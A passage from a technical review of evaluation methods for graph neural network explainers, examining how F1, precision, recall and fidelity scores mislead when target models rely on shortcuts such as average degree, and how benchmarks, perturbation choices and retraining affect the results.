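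The cut-offs probably differ as well. Yin and colleagues report precision and AUC but no recall, F1, random baseline or cut-off. IDEA's precision of 45.65 on Alkane-Carbonyl is possible only if the explanation is at most about 2.2 times the size of the annotation. With the annotated share inferred from Luo and colleagues' results, that limit is about 11% of the bonds, well below a budget of 30%.

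Even the reported improvements are on different scales. Yin and colleagues state that IDEA improves average precision by 48.71%, a relative gain from 40.50 to 60.22, or about 20 points. Luo and colleagues report a gain of 4.14 points in average precision for NICE.

Scoring a fixed number of edges causes more trouble than scoring a fixed share when annotations vary in size. In *Controllable Edge-Type-Specific Interpretation in Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024) explain predictions about which drugs work on which cancer cells. They calculate precision, recall and F1 for the top k edges, but their annotations range from 10 edges to about 11,000. With a k of 50, for example, recall could reach 100% for the smallest annotation but would stay below 0.5% for the largest.

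Their definition of recall avoids such low values by changing the denominator. They describe recall as the share of the explainer's correct edges that appear in its top k. Suppose 5,000 edges are annotated, 60 of the 100 edges an explainer returns are correct, and 40 of those 60 are in the top 50. Ordinary recall at 50 is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. Under their description it is 40/60, or 67%, because the annotated edges that the explainer never returned do not count.

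Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use the target model's prediction to set the number of edges. They remove edges in order of importance until the prediction changes, up to a maximum of 100. They then repeat the removal in random orders and count how often the explainer's order lowers the model's output faster. Across about two million explanations, several widely used explainers did poorly. The test uses no annotated edges, so it measures faithfulness and cannot replace precision or recall. But its score includes a random baseline, which most F1 tables lack.

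### What a results table needs

A precision, recall or F1 score is readable only if the reader can work out what a random explainer and a perfect one would have scored under the same conditions. That requires the following information:

- The version of the dataset, the accuracy of the target model, and which graphs count. Scores may cover all graphs, only those with annotations, or only those the model classifies correctly. Proszewska and colleagues checked the last choice on two tasks and found that it changed node scores by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, with one exception of 0.26.
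- The annotated share among those graphs, and the rule for graphs with several valid annotations.
- The cut-off rule and the average number of edges each explainer actually returned.
- Precision and recall alongside F1, with random selection scored in the same way.
- Whether F1 is an average over graphs or comes from average precision and recall, and whether AUC uses the full scores.

F1 is never higher than the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over graphs. On Mutagenicity, ReFine has a precision of 34.43, a recall of 40.24 and an F1 of 43.60. The mean of the first two is 37.3, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong or comes from different graphs.

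Fidelity tables should also include random selection. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) found in experiments on nine datasets that random edges were about as faithful to the target model as the output of established explainers, and sometimes more so. Studies of counterfactual explanations do better at reporting size. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) reports it alongside success rates. On one dataset, its method, XPlore, changed every prediction while CF-GNNExplainer changed half, but XPlore's edits were more than three times as large.

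The spread of scores between graphs is also useful. Luo and colleagues give standard deviations over five seeds, and for NICE on Indole the deviation is 0.00 for every measure. Repeating the explanation therefore changes the scores little, but these deviations don't measure how much the scores vary between molecules.

The Alkane-Carbonyl results would look like this with sizes and baselines included. The brackets contain the score of random selection and the highest possible score for an explanation of that size. The size of GNNExplainer's explanations comes from its published precision and recall, and its bracketed values come from that size.

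| Explainer | Bonds kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 30% | 16.1 (5.2, 17.2) | 97.6 (33.9, 100) | 27.3 (8.9, 29.4) |
| GNNExplainer | 12.5% | 24.8 (5.2, 41.4) | 60.0 (12.5, 100) | 32.2 (7.3, 58.5) |

GNNExplainer still has the higher F1, but it gets only about half of the way from the random-selection score to the best possible score for its size, while NICE gets 90% of the way.

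## Two ways to solve one task, only one of them annotated

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* that in three of four artificial datasets, a target model can label every graph correctly using only the average degree (the average number of connections per node), without detecting the annotated motif.

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
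|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | Five-node ring | House | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | No motif | 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house | Grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue house | Green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

A model can label every BA2Motif graph correctly by counting edges. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge. Each edge has two ends, so the average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. The averages of 2.00 and 2.08 fit 25-node graphs, with 25 edges in each ring graph and 26 in each house graph.

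HouseColors is a control. Both classes contain houses and differ only in node color, so a model can't use average degree to tell them apart.

### What the explanations showed

Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network on each dataset. GIN and GC, two convolutional networks, learn separate weights for each layer. GESN, a graph echo state network, repeats one layer with fixed random weights and trains only its classifier. All three reached 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test graphs of all four datasets.

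The researchers then explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and CAM (class activation mapping), which splits the network's output into a contribution from each node. They scored the explanations against the motif and against an alternative annotation, which marks every node with more than three connections because such nodes raise the average. The scores are ROC AUC values for nodes, not edges. Each cell below shows the score against the motif, then an arrow, then the score against the high-degree nodes.

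| Dataset | Explainer | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.412 | 0.893 → 0.958 |
| BA2Motif | CAM | 0.769 → 1.0 | 0.911 → 0.812 | 0.843 → 0.965 |
| BA2grid | Integrated Gradients | 0.808 → 1.0 | 0.863 → 1.0 | 0.904 → 0.952 |
| BA2grid | CAM | 0.806 → 1.0 | 0.954 → 0.822 | 1.0 → 0.731 |
| GridHouse | Integrated Gradients | 0.777 → 0.987 | 0.834 → 1.0 | 0.823 → 1.0 |
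| GridHouse | CAM | 0.696 → 1.0 | 0.903 → 0.847 | 0.953 → 0.900 |

On BA2Motif, when the annotation changes, the score for Integrated Gradients explanations of GESN rises from 0.776 to perfect, while the score for GIN falls from perfect to 0.412, which is worse than random. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use average degree and that GIN and GC learned the motif.

The evidence is good for GESN. Both explainers match the high-degree nodes better on all three datasets. On HouseColors, where average degree is useless, GESN's explanations match the houses, with scores of 0.963 and 0.994.

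The evidence about the other two networks is mixed. For GIN on BA2grid and GridHouse, Integrated Gradients matches the high-degree nodes perfectly, but CAM matches the motif better. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the use of gradients. The nodes in these datasets carry no information, so those with the most connections have the most influence on the output. If they are right, Integrated Gradients' perfect scores for GESN are also weak evidence, and the conclusion about GESN depends on CAM. For GC on BA2Motif, both explainers match the high-degree nodes better, which contradicts the claim that GC learned the motif there.

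The alternative annotation is also easy to match, because any explanation whose scores rise with degree gets 1.0.

Fontanesi and colleagues left GNNExplainer out of the second comparison because its scores against the motif were mostly close to random. But if the model ignores the motif, a faithful explainer may well score low against it. Dropping GNNExplainer for this reason, at least for GESN, repeats the mistake they warn about.

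### The same reversal with edges

Average degree is hard to annotate as a set of edges because every edge contributes equally to it. A faithful explainer would score all edges equally, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. The reversal is easier to see with a cue that has a definite location, such as the chlorine atom that stood in for a nitro group.

Suppose a graph has 26 edges. Six of them form a house, and eight others meet at a hub elsewhere in the graph. In the graph's dataset, every graph with a house also has a hub, and the remaining graphs have neither. The annotation marks the house, but the target model detects only the hub.

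Two explainers each return eight edges, about 30% of the graph. The faithful one returns seven hub edges and one house edge. The other ignores the target model and picks edges on closed loops. The only loops in the graph are in the house, so this explainer returns all six house edges and adds two hub edges to reach eight.

| Explanation | Precision, house | Recall, house | F1, house | Precision, hub | Recall, hub | F1, hub |
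|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Unfaithful | 0.75 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random, expected | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.264 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

Scoring against the house would rank the unfaithful explainer far ahead and place the faithful one below random selection. The faithful explainer loses points because it describes the model correctly. The unfaithful one would have an F1 of 0.857 for any target model, including an untrained one.

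The comparison can be unfair even when both explainers are given the same target model. Any difference in scores then comes from the explainers, but which one scores higher depends on whether the model uses the annotated edges.

### What high accuracy rules out

Accuracy only compares predicted labels with correct ones. If two rules give the same label for every graph that a generator can produce, no test set from that generator can distinguish them, however large. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy on BA2Motif either by detecting houses or by counting edges.

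High accuracy rules out some substitutes. If a cue gives the correct label for 90% of graphs, a model with 98% accuracy must also use something else, though it may still rely on the cue for most graphs. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* discards models with a training accuracy below 95%, so the remaining models could still use a rule that fails on 5% of graphs.

If two rules agree on every graph in a dataset, telling them apart requires graphs from outside it. For example, adding one edge to the random part of a BA2Motif ring graph would raise its average degree to 2.08 without creating a house. A model that relies on average degree should then change its prediction, while a model that detects houses should not. Fontanesi and colleagues instead inferred the rules from explanations, so their conclusions about the models depend on the explainers they were examining.

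### The pitfalls that Faber and colleagues described

Three years earlier, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, had warned about mismatches between models and annotations. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarizes the pitfalls they identified:

- A model may have a default answer. If it predicts class 0 unless it detects the motif of class 1, it never uses the motif of class 0, and no faithful explainer can find that motif.
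- Evidence may be redundant. When part of a motif is enough for the prediction, as with the triangle in the BA-Shapes house, an explainer has no reason to return the rest.
- The annotated structure may be trivial to find. The nearest neighbors of the explained node may match it, or the nodes that a random walk from there visits most often (personalized PageRank). An explainer can then score well without reflecting the model.
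- The target model may be weak, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the annotation. The explainer then gets a low score that the model caused.

Default answers, redundant evidence and unsuitable models all lower the scores of faithful explainers. Trivial explanations, which are common in the older datasets, instead raise the scores of unfaithful explainers. Chaszczewicz reports that when Amara and colleagues (2022) tested simple baselines such as PageRank on the early synthetic benchmarks, the baselines almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers.

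Later papers use the term "redundant evidence" in different ways. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) applies it to graphs with several correct explanations, such as a molecule with two benzene rings, but not to a model that needs only part of one ring.

Agarwal and colleagues also designed their generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid trivial explanations and weak predictors. A generator can make the annotation harder to find, but no dataset can guarantee a strong predictor, because that depends on the network and its training.

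### Does the score grade the model or the explainer?

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, that comparing explanations of image classifiers with ground truth mainly evaluates the model, not the explanation method. Explainers look better on a model that uses the expected evidence than on one that uses something else.

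The results of Fontanesi and colleagues partly support this. On the three datasets that can be solved using average degree, replacing one network with another changed the score against the motif by 0.11 on average, while swapping Integrated Gradients for CAM changed it by only 0.07. But replacing either of them with GNNExplainer lowered the score by 0.27 on average, more than changing the network did. "Mainly" is therefore too strong for these data, because the score depends on both the model and the explainer.

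### Closing off the alternatives

One reply is that careless benchmarks are at fault. *Explaining the Explainers* takes this view and presents several datasets designed with the warnings of Faber and colleagues in mind. In its grid dataset, the random graphs have 15 to 30 nodes in the class without a grid and 6 to 21 in the class with one. The grid adds nine nodes, so the average size is the same in both classes and a model cannot rely on size.

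Average degree still gives the label away. The ranges that Fontanesi and colleagues report for BA2grid are exactly what these sizes would produce if every new node in the random graph brings one edge. Such a graph is a tree with n nodes and n − 1 edges. The grid adds 9 nodes, 12 edges and a connecting edge:

average degree without a grid = 2(n − 1) / n = 2 − 2/n

average degree with a grid = 2(n + 12) / (n + 9) = 2 + 6/(n + 9)

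The average is always below 2 without a grid and always above 2 with one, so no choice of sizes can close the gap.

A wider range of tree sizes in GridHouse would make the classes overlap in average degree. For example, a 21-node tree with both motifs attached would have an average degree of 2.29, which falls within the range of class 0. Another shortcut would remain, because the number of edges minus the number of nodes is 5 for a tree with both motifs, 3 with the grid alone and 1 with the house alone, regardless of the size of the tree. A network that adds up its node vectors can compute this difference. Extra random edges in the trees would blur both the average degree and this difference, though other regularities might remain.

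HouseColors avoids these shortcuts because its classes contain the same shapes. The infection benchmark of Faber and colleagues relies instead on the direction in which messages travel. *Explaining the Explainers* describes a simplified version, a directed random graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. A node's label depends on whether it is infected, one or two steps from an infected node, or farther away. A message-passing network can receive information about an infected node only along a path from that node, so such a path has to matter for a node one or two steps away.

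The safeguard is weaker for distant nodes. Their annotation includes every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, on the grounds that the network must check all of them for infection. But a network could predict "distant" by default whenever no sign of infection reaches the node.

### Mining patterns from real molecules

In later work, Fontanesi and colleagues cite these alternative explanations as a weakness of synthetic datasets. OpenGraphXAI, their collection of molecular datasets, uses Weisfeiler–Leman coloring to find the patterns it annotates.

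The coloring first gives each atom a color for its element. In each round, every atom gets a new color determined by its neighbors' previous colors. After one round in nitrobenzene, the nitrogen's color stands for a carbon and two oxygens, and the color of the carbon beside it stands for two carbons and a nitrogen. The other five carbons share a color, since each has two carbon neighbors. In the second round, the two carbons nearest the nitro group get a different color from the other three, because each is next to the carbon bonded to the nitrogen, whose color changed to a distinct one in the first round.

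Information spreads by one bond per round, just as it does in message passing. Researchers have proved that a message-passing network cannot tell apart two graphs that this procedure colors identically. Fontanesi and colleagues use the colors to build a dataset as follows:

1. They color the atoms of every molecule for several rounds and record which colors occur in each molecule.
2. For each color, they count the molecules of either class that contain it, and they keep the colors with the largest differences.
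3. They choose a color for one class, or a separate color for each class, and discard all molecules that break the resulting rule.
4. They annotate every atom that has the chosen color, along with its surroundings. A color from round three covers all atoms within three bonds.

This guarantees that a message-passing network with enough layers can learn the rule, but not that a trained network did learn it. The filter removes molecules in which the chosen color disagrees with the label, but other colors may agree with the label just as well. For instance, an atom's round-three color depends on the round-two colors of its neighbors, and one of those may already separate the classes. The procedure does not check for such colors, although it has already computed them.

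The published results for the charlie dataset contain a clear example. The annotated pattern for class 0 comes from round zero, so it is a single chemical element. The pattern for class 1 comes from round three. The target model has only one message-passing layer, so each atom's vector covers just one bond in every direction, yet the model classifies the test molecules with an F1 of 1.000. It cannot have detected the whole three-bond pattern, but it can get every label right by checking for the element and predicting class 1 when the element is absent, which is the default answer that Faber and colleagues warned about.

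The explanation scores fit this account. Integrated Gradients has a ROC AUC of 1.000 for class 0 but 0.406 for class 1, where even the best explainer reaches only 0.599. The low class 1 scores do not show that the explainers failed.

On another dataset, november, a low score is more likely due to the explainer. For the same model, CAM scores 1.000 and a simple gradient method scores 0.018. CAM splits the model's output exactly, so its perfect score is good evidence that the annotated atoms contribute most to the prediction.

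A large collection also makes rankings more reliable. Fontanesi and colleagues calculate that their comparison of explainers needed at least seven datasets to reach significance at the 1% level. But significance only means that the ranking by agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. If many target models learned the same kind of substitute, the ranking could be significant but wrong about faithfulness.

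### A target model with known weights

In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) set the model's weights themselves to remove the uncertainty about what it learned. Their network imitates label propagation, in which each node takes the majority label of its labeled neighbors.

They call a set of edges important if removing the whole set overturns the prediction but removing only part of it does not. An edge belongs to the correct explanation if it is in at least one such set. For a two-layer network, they prove that the correct explanation includes every path that carries the predicted label to the explained node through a neighbor that also takes that label. Redundant paths count as correct because the network uses them.

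Explainers still made mistakes, often giving high scores to edges leading into a neighbor whose own connection to the explained node did not matter. Because the annotation follows from the weights, a false positive in this experiment is an error about the model. However, the target is a toy model, and an explainer that handles majority votes well may do worse on a network trained on molecules.

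## Testing the annotated edges on the model itself

The annotated edges have an F1 of 1 by definition, whether or not the target model relies on them. Researchers can check whether it does by running a fidelity test with the annotated edges as the explanation. If the model relies on these edges, they should preserve its prediction better than the same number of other edges.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the two common fidelity scores as differences in probability, averaged over graphs:

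Fid− = P(label | whole graph) − P(label | explanation alone)

Fid+ = P(label | whole graph) − P(label | graph without the explanation)

A low Fid− indicates that the annotated edges are sufficient for the model's prediction, and a high Fid+ indicates that they are necessary. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that a molecule contains a benzene ring. The probability falls to 0.60 when the input contains only the ring's bonds, and to 0.10 when it contains only the other bonds. Fid− is then 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and Fid+ is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the ring is clearly necessary but not quite sufficient.

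Papers define the two scores differently. Zheng and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, while others use the predicted class. *GInX-Eval* takes absolute differences, so an explanation loses points even when it raises the model's confidence. Neither score accounts for size, and the whole graph gets the best possible value on both, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of equal size.

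### Annotated bonds against random bonds

Luo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the GINs they used as target models. They took test molecules that the model had correctly classified as positive, left the messages along the annotated bonds intact and set all other messages to zero. For comparison, they kept the same number of randomly chosen bonds, with 20 random selections for each annotation. They measured how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell, counting any rise as zero:

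loss = max(0, log P(class | whole graph) − log P(class | kept bonds))

The table gives the average loss. Its last two columns come from a variant that replaces messages with noise instead of zeros.

| Task | Annotated, masking | Random, masking | Annotated, noise | Random, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
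| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With ordinary masking, the annotated bonds preserved the prediction less well than random bonds on Mutagenicity, Benzene and Fluoride-Carbonyl. They did clearly better only on Rings-Max. The difference on Alkane-Carbonyl means little, because the test set has fewer than 40 positive molecules and their losses vary widely. Luo and colleagues wanted to compare masking with noise and do not discuss how annotated bonds compare with random ones.

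The most surprising result is on Benzene, where random bonds preserved the prediction much better than the annotated rings did, even though a few random bonds will rarely form a ring. When a molecule had several separate rings, the researchers tested each one and averaged the results, so every graph reduced to annotated bonds still contained a complete benzene ring and the correct answer was still positive.

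One interpretation is that the model relies on other edges. It could have learned features that often occur alongside a benzene ring, and its 93% accuracy does not rule this out.

The other reading is that the reduced graph is unlike anything in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. Zheng and colleagues point out that a low error rate only guarantees sensible outputs on typical graphs, and an explanation on its own is not typical. In their example, the nitro group that makes a molecule mutagenic has two edges, while the training data consist of whole molecules. *GInX-Eval* found that a model's internal vectors for fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the model classified the fragments as non-toxic.

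Distribution shift could also affect annotated bonds more than random ones. The six bonds of a ring touch only six atoms, so atoms outside the ring receive no messages. Six scattered bonds can touch up to twelve atoms, so more of the molecule still resembles the network's training data.

Another measurement provides evidence against distribution shift as the explanation for Benzene. Luo and colleagues measured how far the molecule's pooled vector moved, relative to its length. It moved by 3% with the annotated bonds and by 11% with random ones, so the graph with the annotated bonds stayed closer to the original but lost more of the prediction. This evidence is not decisive, because a small move can matter if the classifier is sensitive in that direction. On Mutagenicity, the annotated bonds moved the vector further than random ones, by 77% against 46%, as expected under distribution shift.

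The size of the losses is uncertain. By the published formula, the mean loss of 0.77 leaves 46% of the original probability, and with a standard deviation of 0.26, fewer than 3% of molecules could have lost nine tenths of their probability or more. But the paper reports a cluster of Benzene predictions with a confidence near zero. It also calls the loss normalized, so some unstated normalization may explain the mismatch. That would probably not change which selection did better.

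The experiment also doesn't show whether the annotated bonds are necessary for a prediction, because Luo and colleagues kept them but did not report what happened when they removed them. A ring can be necessary without being sufficient, so keeping its bonds cannot settle whether it is necessary.

### What masking and noise do to messages

Luo and colleagues give a formula for the shrinkage that masking causes and that NICE is designed to avoid. They measure the scale of a layer by the average squared length of its messages. If edge e has mask value ρ and carries a share η of the layer's total squared length, then

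scale after masking / scale before masking = sum over all edges of ρ² × η

Suppose an edge carries 40% of the total, its mask value is 0.5 and all other edges are intact. The layer then keeps 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 of its scale, and three such layers give a product of 0.34. The proof treats each layer separately and holds its input fixed, so this product measures accumulated shrinkage but does not predict the exact size of the final signal. In their measurements on GCNs and GINs, though, the gap between masked and original messages persisted or widened from layer to layer.

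Shrinkage alone cannot easily explain why annotated bonds did worse than random ones. Both selections keep the same number of bonds, so they lose about the same amount of signal unless their messages differ greatly in length.

The noise variant works like NICE with every gate either open or closed, so it replaces each unselected message with pure noise of the same length. But each atom still receives the same number of messages, and their lengths may carry information too. The replacement also preserves only the length of each message, not the length of their sum. Two identical messages of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, while two in random directions typically add up to a length of about 1.4. The noisy vectors are also unlike those the network processed in training.

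With noise, the losses on Rings-Count almost disappeared for both annotated and random bonds. Random bonds pass this test so easily that it provides little evidence about the annotation. Perhaps the model can estimate the number of rings from the number of messages each atom receives, which noise does not hide.

Luo and colleagues report that noise reduced the loss for annotated bonds by an average of 78.8% over the two ring tasks. On the other four tasks, noise increased the loss in six of eight comparisons. They acknowledge that stable message lengths do not guarantee a stable prediction.

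Noise reversed the order of annotated and random bonds on Fluoride-Carbonyl. On Mutagenicity the gap narrowed from 0.24 to 0.08, mainly because the random bonds did worse. The gap on Benzene stayed large under both methods, so the Benzene model is the most likely to rely on something other than the annotated ring.

### When F1 and fidelity rank explainers alike

Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of score can agree. Tan and colleagues count how often an explanation passes each half of the fidelity test. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of graphs for which the explanation alone preserves the predicted class. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share for which removing it changes the class. They combine the two in the same way as precision and recall:

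F_NS = 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS)

On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and the filtered mutagenicity data, F_NS ranked four explainers in the same order as F1. Four explainers can be ordered in 24 ways, so three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Tan and colleagues conclude that F_NS can be used in place of F1 when a dataset has no annotation.

The mutagenicity results show how much a rank correlation leaves out. All columns in the table are percentages except the last. Gem, the only explainer in the table not yet mentioned, trains a network to generate explanations.

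| Explainer | F1 | PS | PN | F_NS | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 72.56 | 100.00 | 97.44 | 98.70 | 14.95 |
| GNNExplainer | 68.85 | 97.44 | 71.79 | 82.67 | 15.00 |
| Gem | 54.68 | 76.42 | 83.01 | 79.58 | 15.00 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 47.39 | 7.48 | 96.26 | 13.88 | 7.72 |

GNNExplainer leads Gem by 14 points on F1 but only 3 on F_NS, while Gem leads CF-GNNExplainer by 7 points on F1 and 66 on F_NS. Explanation size probably accounts for part of the 66-point gap, because CF-GNNExplainer returned about half as many edges as the others and its explanations were rarely sufficient.

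CF²'s explanations pass almost every fidelity test, although about a third of their edges are not annotated. This is less impressive because CF² searches directly for explanations that are both sufficient and necessary. Tan and colleagues did not calculate F_NS for the annotation or for random edges, so we can't tell whether the annotation would have scored highest.

### Removing only a few edges at a time

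Zheng and colleagues try to reduce distribution shift by changing less of the graph. For their robust version of Fid+, they remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10% instead of removing all of them. For Fid−, they keep the explanation and a random 90% of the other edges. They average the results over 50 random draws. One draw is not enough because it often changes nothing. An explanation with two edges, for example, stays intact in 81% of draws.

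The scores were tested by altering the annotation by known amounts. The test removed between 0% and 90% of the annotated edges, added between 0% and 90% of the other edges, and counted how many edges differed from the original annotation. As this count grows, a good Fid+ should fall, with a rank correlation of −1, and a good Fid− should rise, with a rank correlation of 1.

| Target model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
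|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

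The robust scores follow the annotation almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while the ordinary scores often do not. This is good evidence that the ordinary scores can fail because computing them changes too much of the graph. If these models did not use the annotated edges, smaller changes would be unlikely to have produced such regular results.

Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each share of added edges, because fidelity scores tend to be higher for larger explanations. The results therefore show that the robust scores respond to missing annotated edges, but not that they fall when extra edges are added.

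In the exception, a GIN on Tree-Grid (a binary tree with small grids attached), every fidelity score ran in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalizes poorly on this task. It may instead rely on edges outside the grid, in which case the fidelity scores are right and the annotation is the wrong standard. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it uses distance from the annotation as the correct answer. The perfect correlation they report for AUC is also no evidence in its favor, because AUC is calculated from the same annotation.

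Their formal definition of an explanation has a related gap. It requires that, once the explanation is known, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the model's output. In the earlier example, the model detects chlorine in a dataset where chlorine and nitro groups always occur together. The nitro group predicts that model's output perfectly, so it would count as an explanation even though the model ignores it. Fidelity tests have to change the graph to catch this error. Removing the nitro group while leaving the chlorine in place would not change the output, which would show that the model doesn't use the nitro group.

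Zheng and colleagues also mention OAR, a method from the same year that evaluates explanations through adversarial robustness, meaning how well a prediction withstands deliberately chosen changes to its input.

### Retraining on the reduced graphs

*GInX-Eval* deals with distribution shift by training the model further on the reduced graphs. It removes the top 10% of edges in an explainer's ranking from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the model and records its test error. It repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%.

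The paper compares explainers with three reference rankings. Truth puts the annotated edges first, Inverse puts them last and Random ignores them. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary fidelity scores for these rankings made little sense. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every annotated dataset except Benzene. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs, Inverse scored far higher than anything else.

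Benzene was therefore the only task on which the annotation did well, but it had the greatest loss in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The two studies trained different models and used different versions of the test, so the same annotation can pass in one setting and fail in another.

On a dataset of random graphs with either a house or a grid attached, the three rankings affected accuracy differently after fine-tuning. Under Truth, accuracy fell sharply once 10% of the edges were removed, enough to cover the average annotation. Under Random, it began to fall after 20%, and under Inverse it did not fall. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even under Inverse, where the unannotated edges are removed first. That loss must have come from the model's unfamiliarity with the reduced graphs or from its use of unannotated edges.

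On every annotated dataset except Benzene, however, Random did about as much damage as Truth. One reason is that removing a single edge breaks a motif. If each edge has a 10% chance of removal, a six-edge house loses at least one edge in 47% of graphs, and a 30% chance raises this to 88%.

Fine-tuning also produces a different network from the target model, and that network's accuracy depends on whether the remaining edges contain enough information to learn the task. If the researchers removed chlorine from every molecule, the chlorine detector could learn to use the nitro group instead and stay accurate. *GInX-Eval* would then rate the chlorine bond as uninformative, although the original model relied only on that bond. The paper acknowledges that correlated edges can make each other appear unimportant in this way.

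A study from February 2026 goes further and trains new models under the guidance of explanations. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that the real cause of a label still works as a predictor when other properties of the graphs change. They divide each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, train on one quarter and test on the others. During training, a penalty discourages the model from being sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain in accuracy over a model trained without the penalty:

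EGS = (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without guidance) / accuracy without guidance × 100%

The researchers trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. In the main results, which use an attention-based network called GAT, guidance from the annotation improved balanced accuracy in all 32 settings, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. Balanced accuracy counts both classes equally.

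These gains are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the three test quarters. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the best would still be positive seven times out of eight, or for about 28 of the 32 scores. The evidence for a benefit is therefore weaker than the unbroken run of positive scores suggests.

Under the same rule, a negative score means that guidance from the annotation reduced accuracy on all three test quarters. This happened in two settings for a GIN on Fluoride-Carbonyl. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the annotation may be incomplete or may not suit this type of network.

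Several explainers scored exactly zero on the artificial dataset with triangles because the procedure reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern, which was often a path of three nodes. Such paths occur everywhere, so every node counted as important, leaving nothing to penalize.

EGS measures whether an explanation helps train a better model, which differs from both agreement and faithfulness. An explainer that correctly revealed a model's dependence on a misleading cue would be fully faithful but would get a low EGS. The guided models may still be useful for testing explainers by F1. Zhang and colleagues report high faithfulness scores for the annotated nodes in these models, so the models are more likely than ordinary ones to use what the annotation marks.

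### Two meanings of removing an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, November 2026) shows that fidelity also depends on how the test removes an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on the graph's connections. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero.

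Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbors, and the test keeps only one message, which has a value of 6. Structural deletion removes the other two edges, so the node has one neighbor and receives 6. Message suppression sets the other two messages to zero, but the node still divides by three, so it receives 2.

The two methods give identical results in networks that simply add up their messages, such as a standard GIN. The choice should therefore not affect the masking results of Luo and colleagues, who used GINs. It matters for GCNs, which adjust messages for the number of neighbors, and for attention networks such as GATv2, which weight neighbors against each other.

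The same choice arises when an explainer perturbs a model to calculate its scores. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each kind of removal, and evaluated both versions with both kinds. They measured how much the output fell as they removed up to half of the edges in order of importance. The experiment covered nine datasets, with ten training runs at each of four network depths.

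In all nine tests on GINs, the two kinds of removal gave results within 0.00001 of each other. In nine of the eleven usable combinations of a dataset with a GCN or GATv2, each version of the explainer scored higher under the kind of removal it was built with. A comparison between two explainers can therefore depend on which one was built with the kind of removal used in the test.

The scores also depend on which model output is measured. For a GCN on BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's rankings scored higher under message suppression when the researchers measured the model's raw output for the class, but higher under structural deletion when they measured the probability. Di Mauro and colleagues do not consider either method correct in general. They also state that a high deletion score does not show that an explanation has recovered the annotated edges.

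### Testing explainers without an annotation

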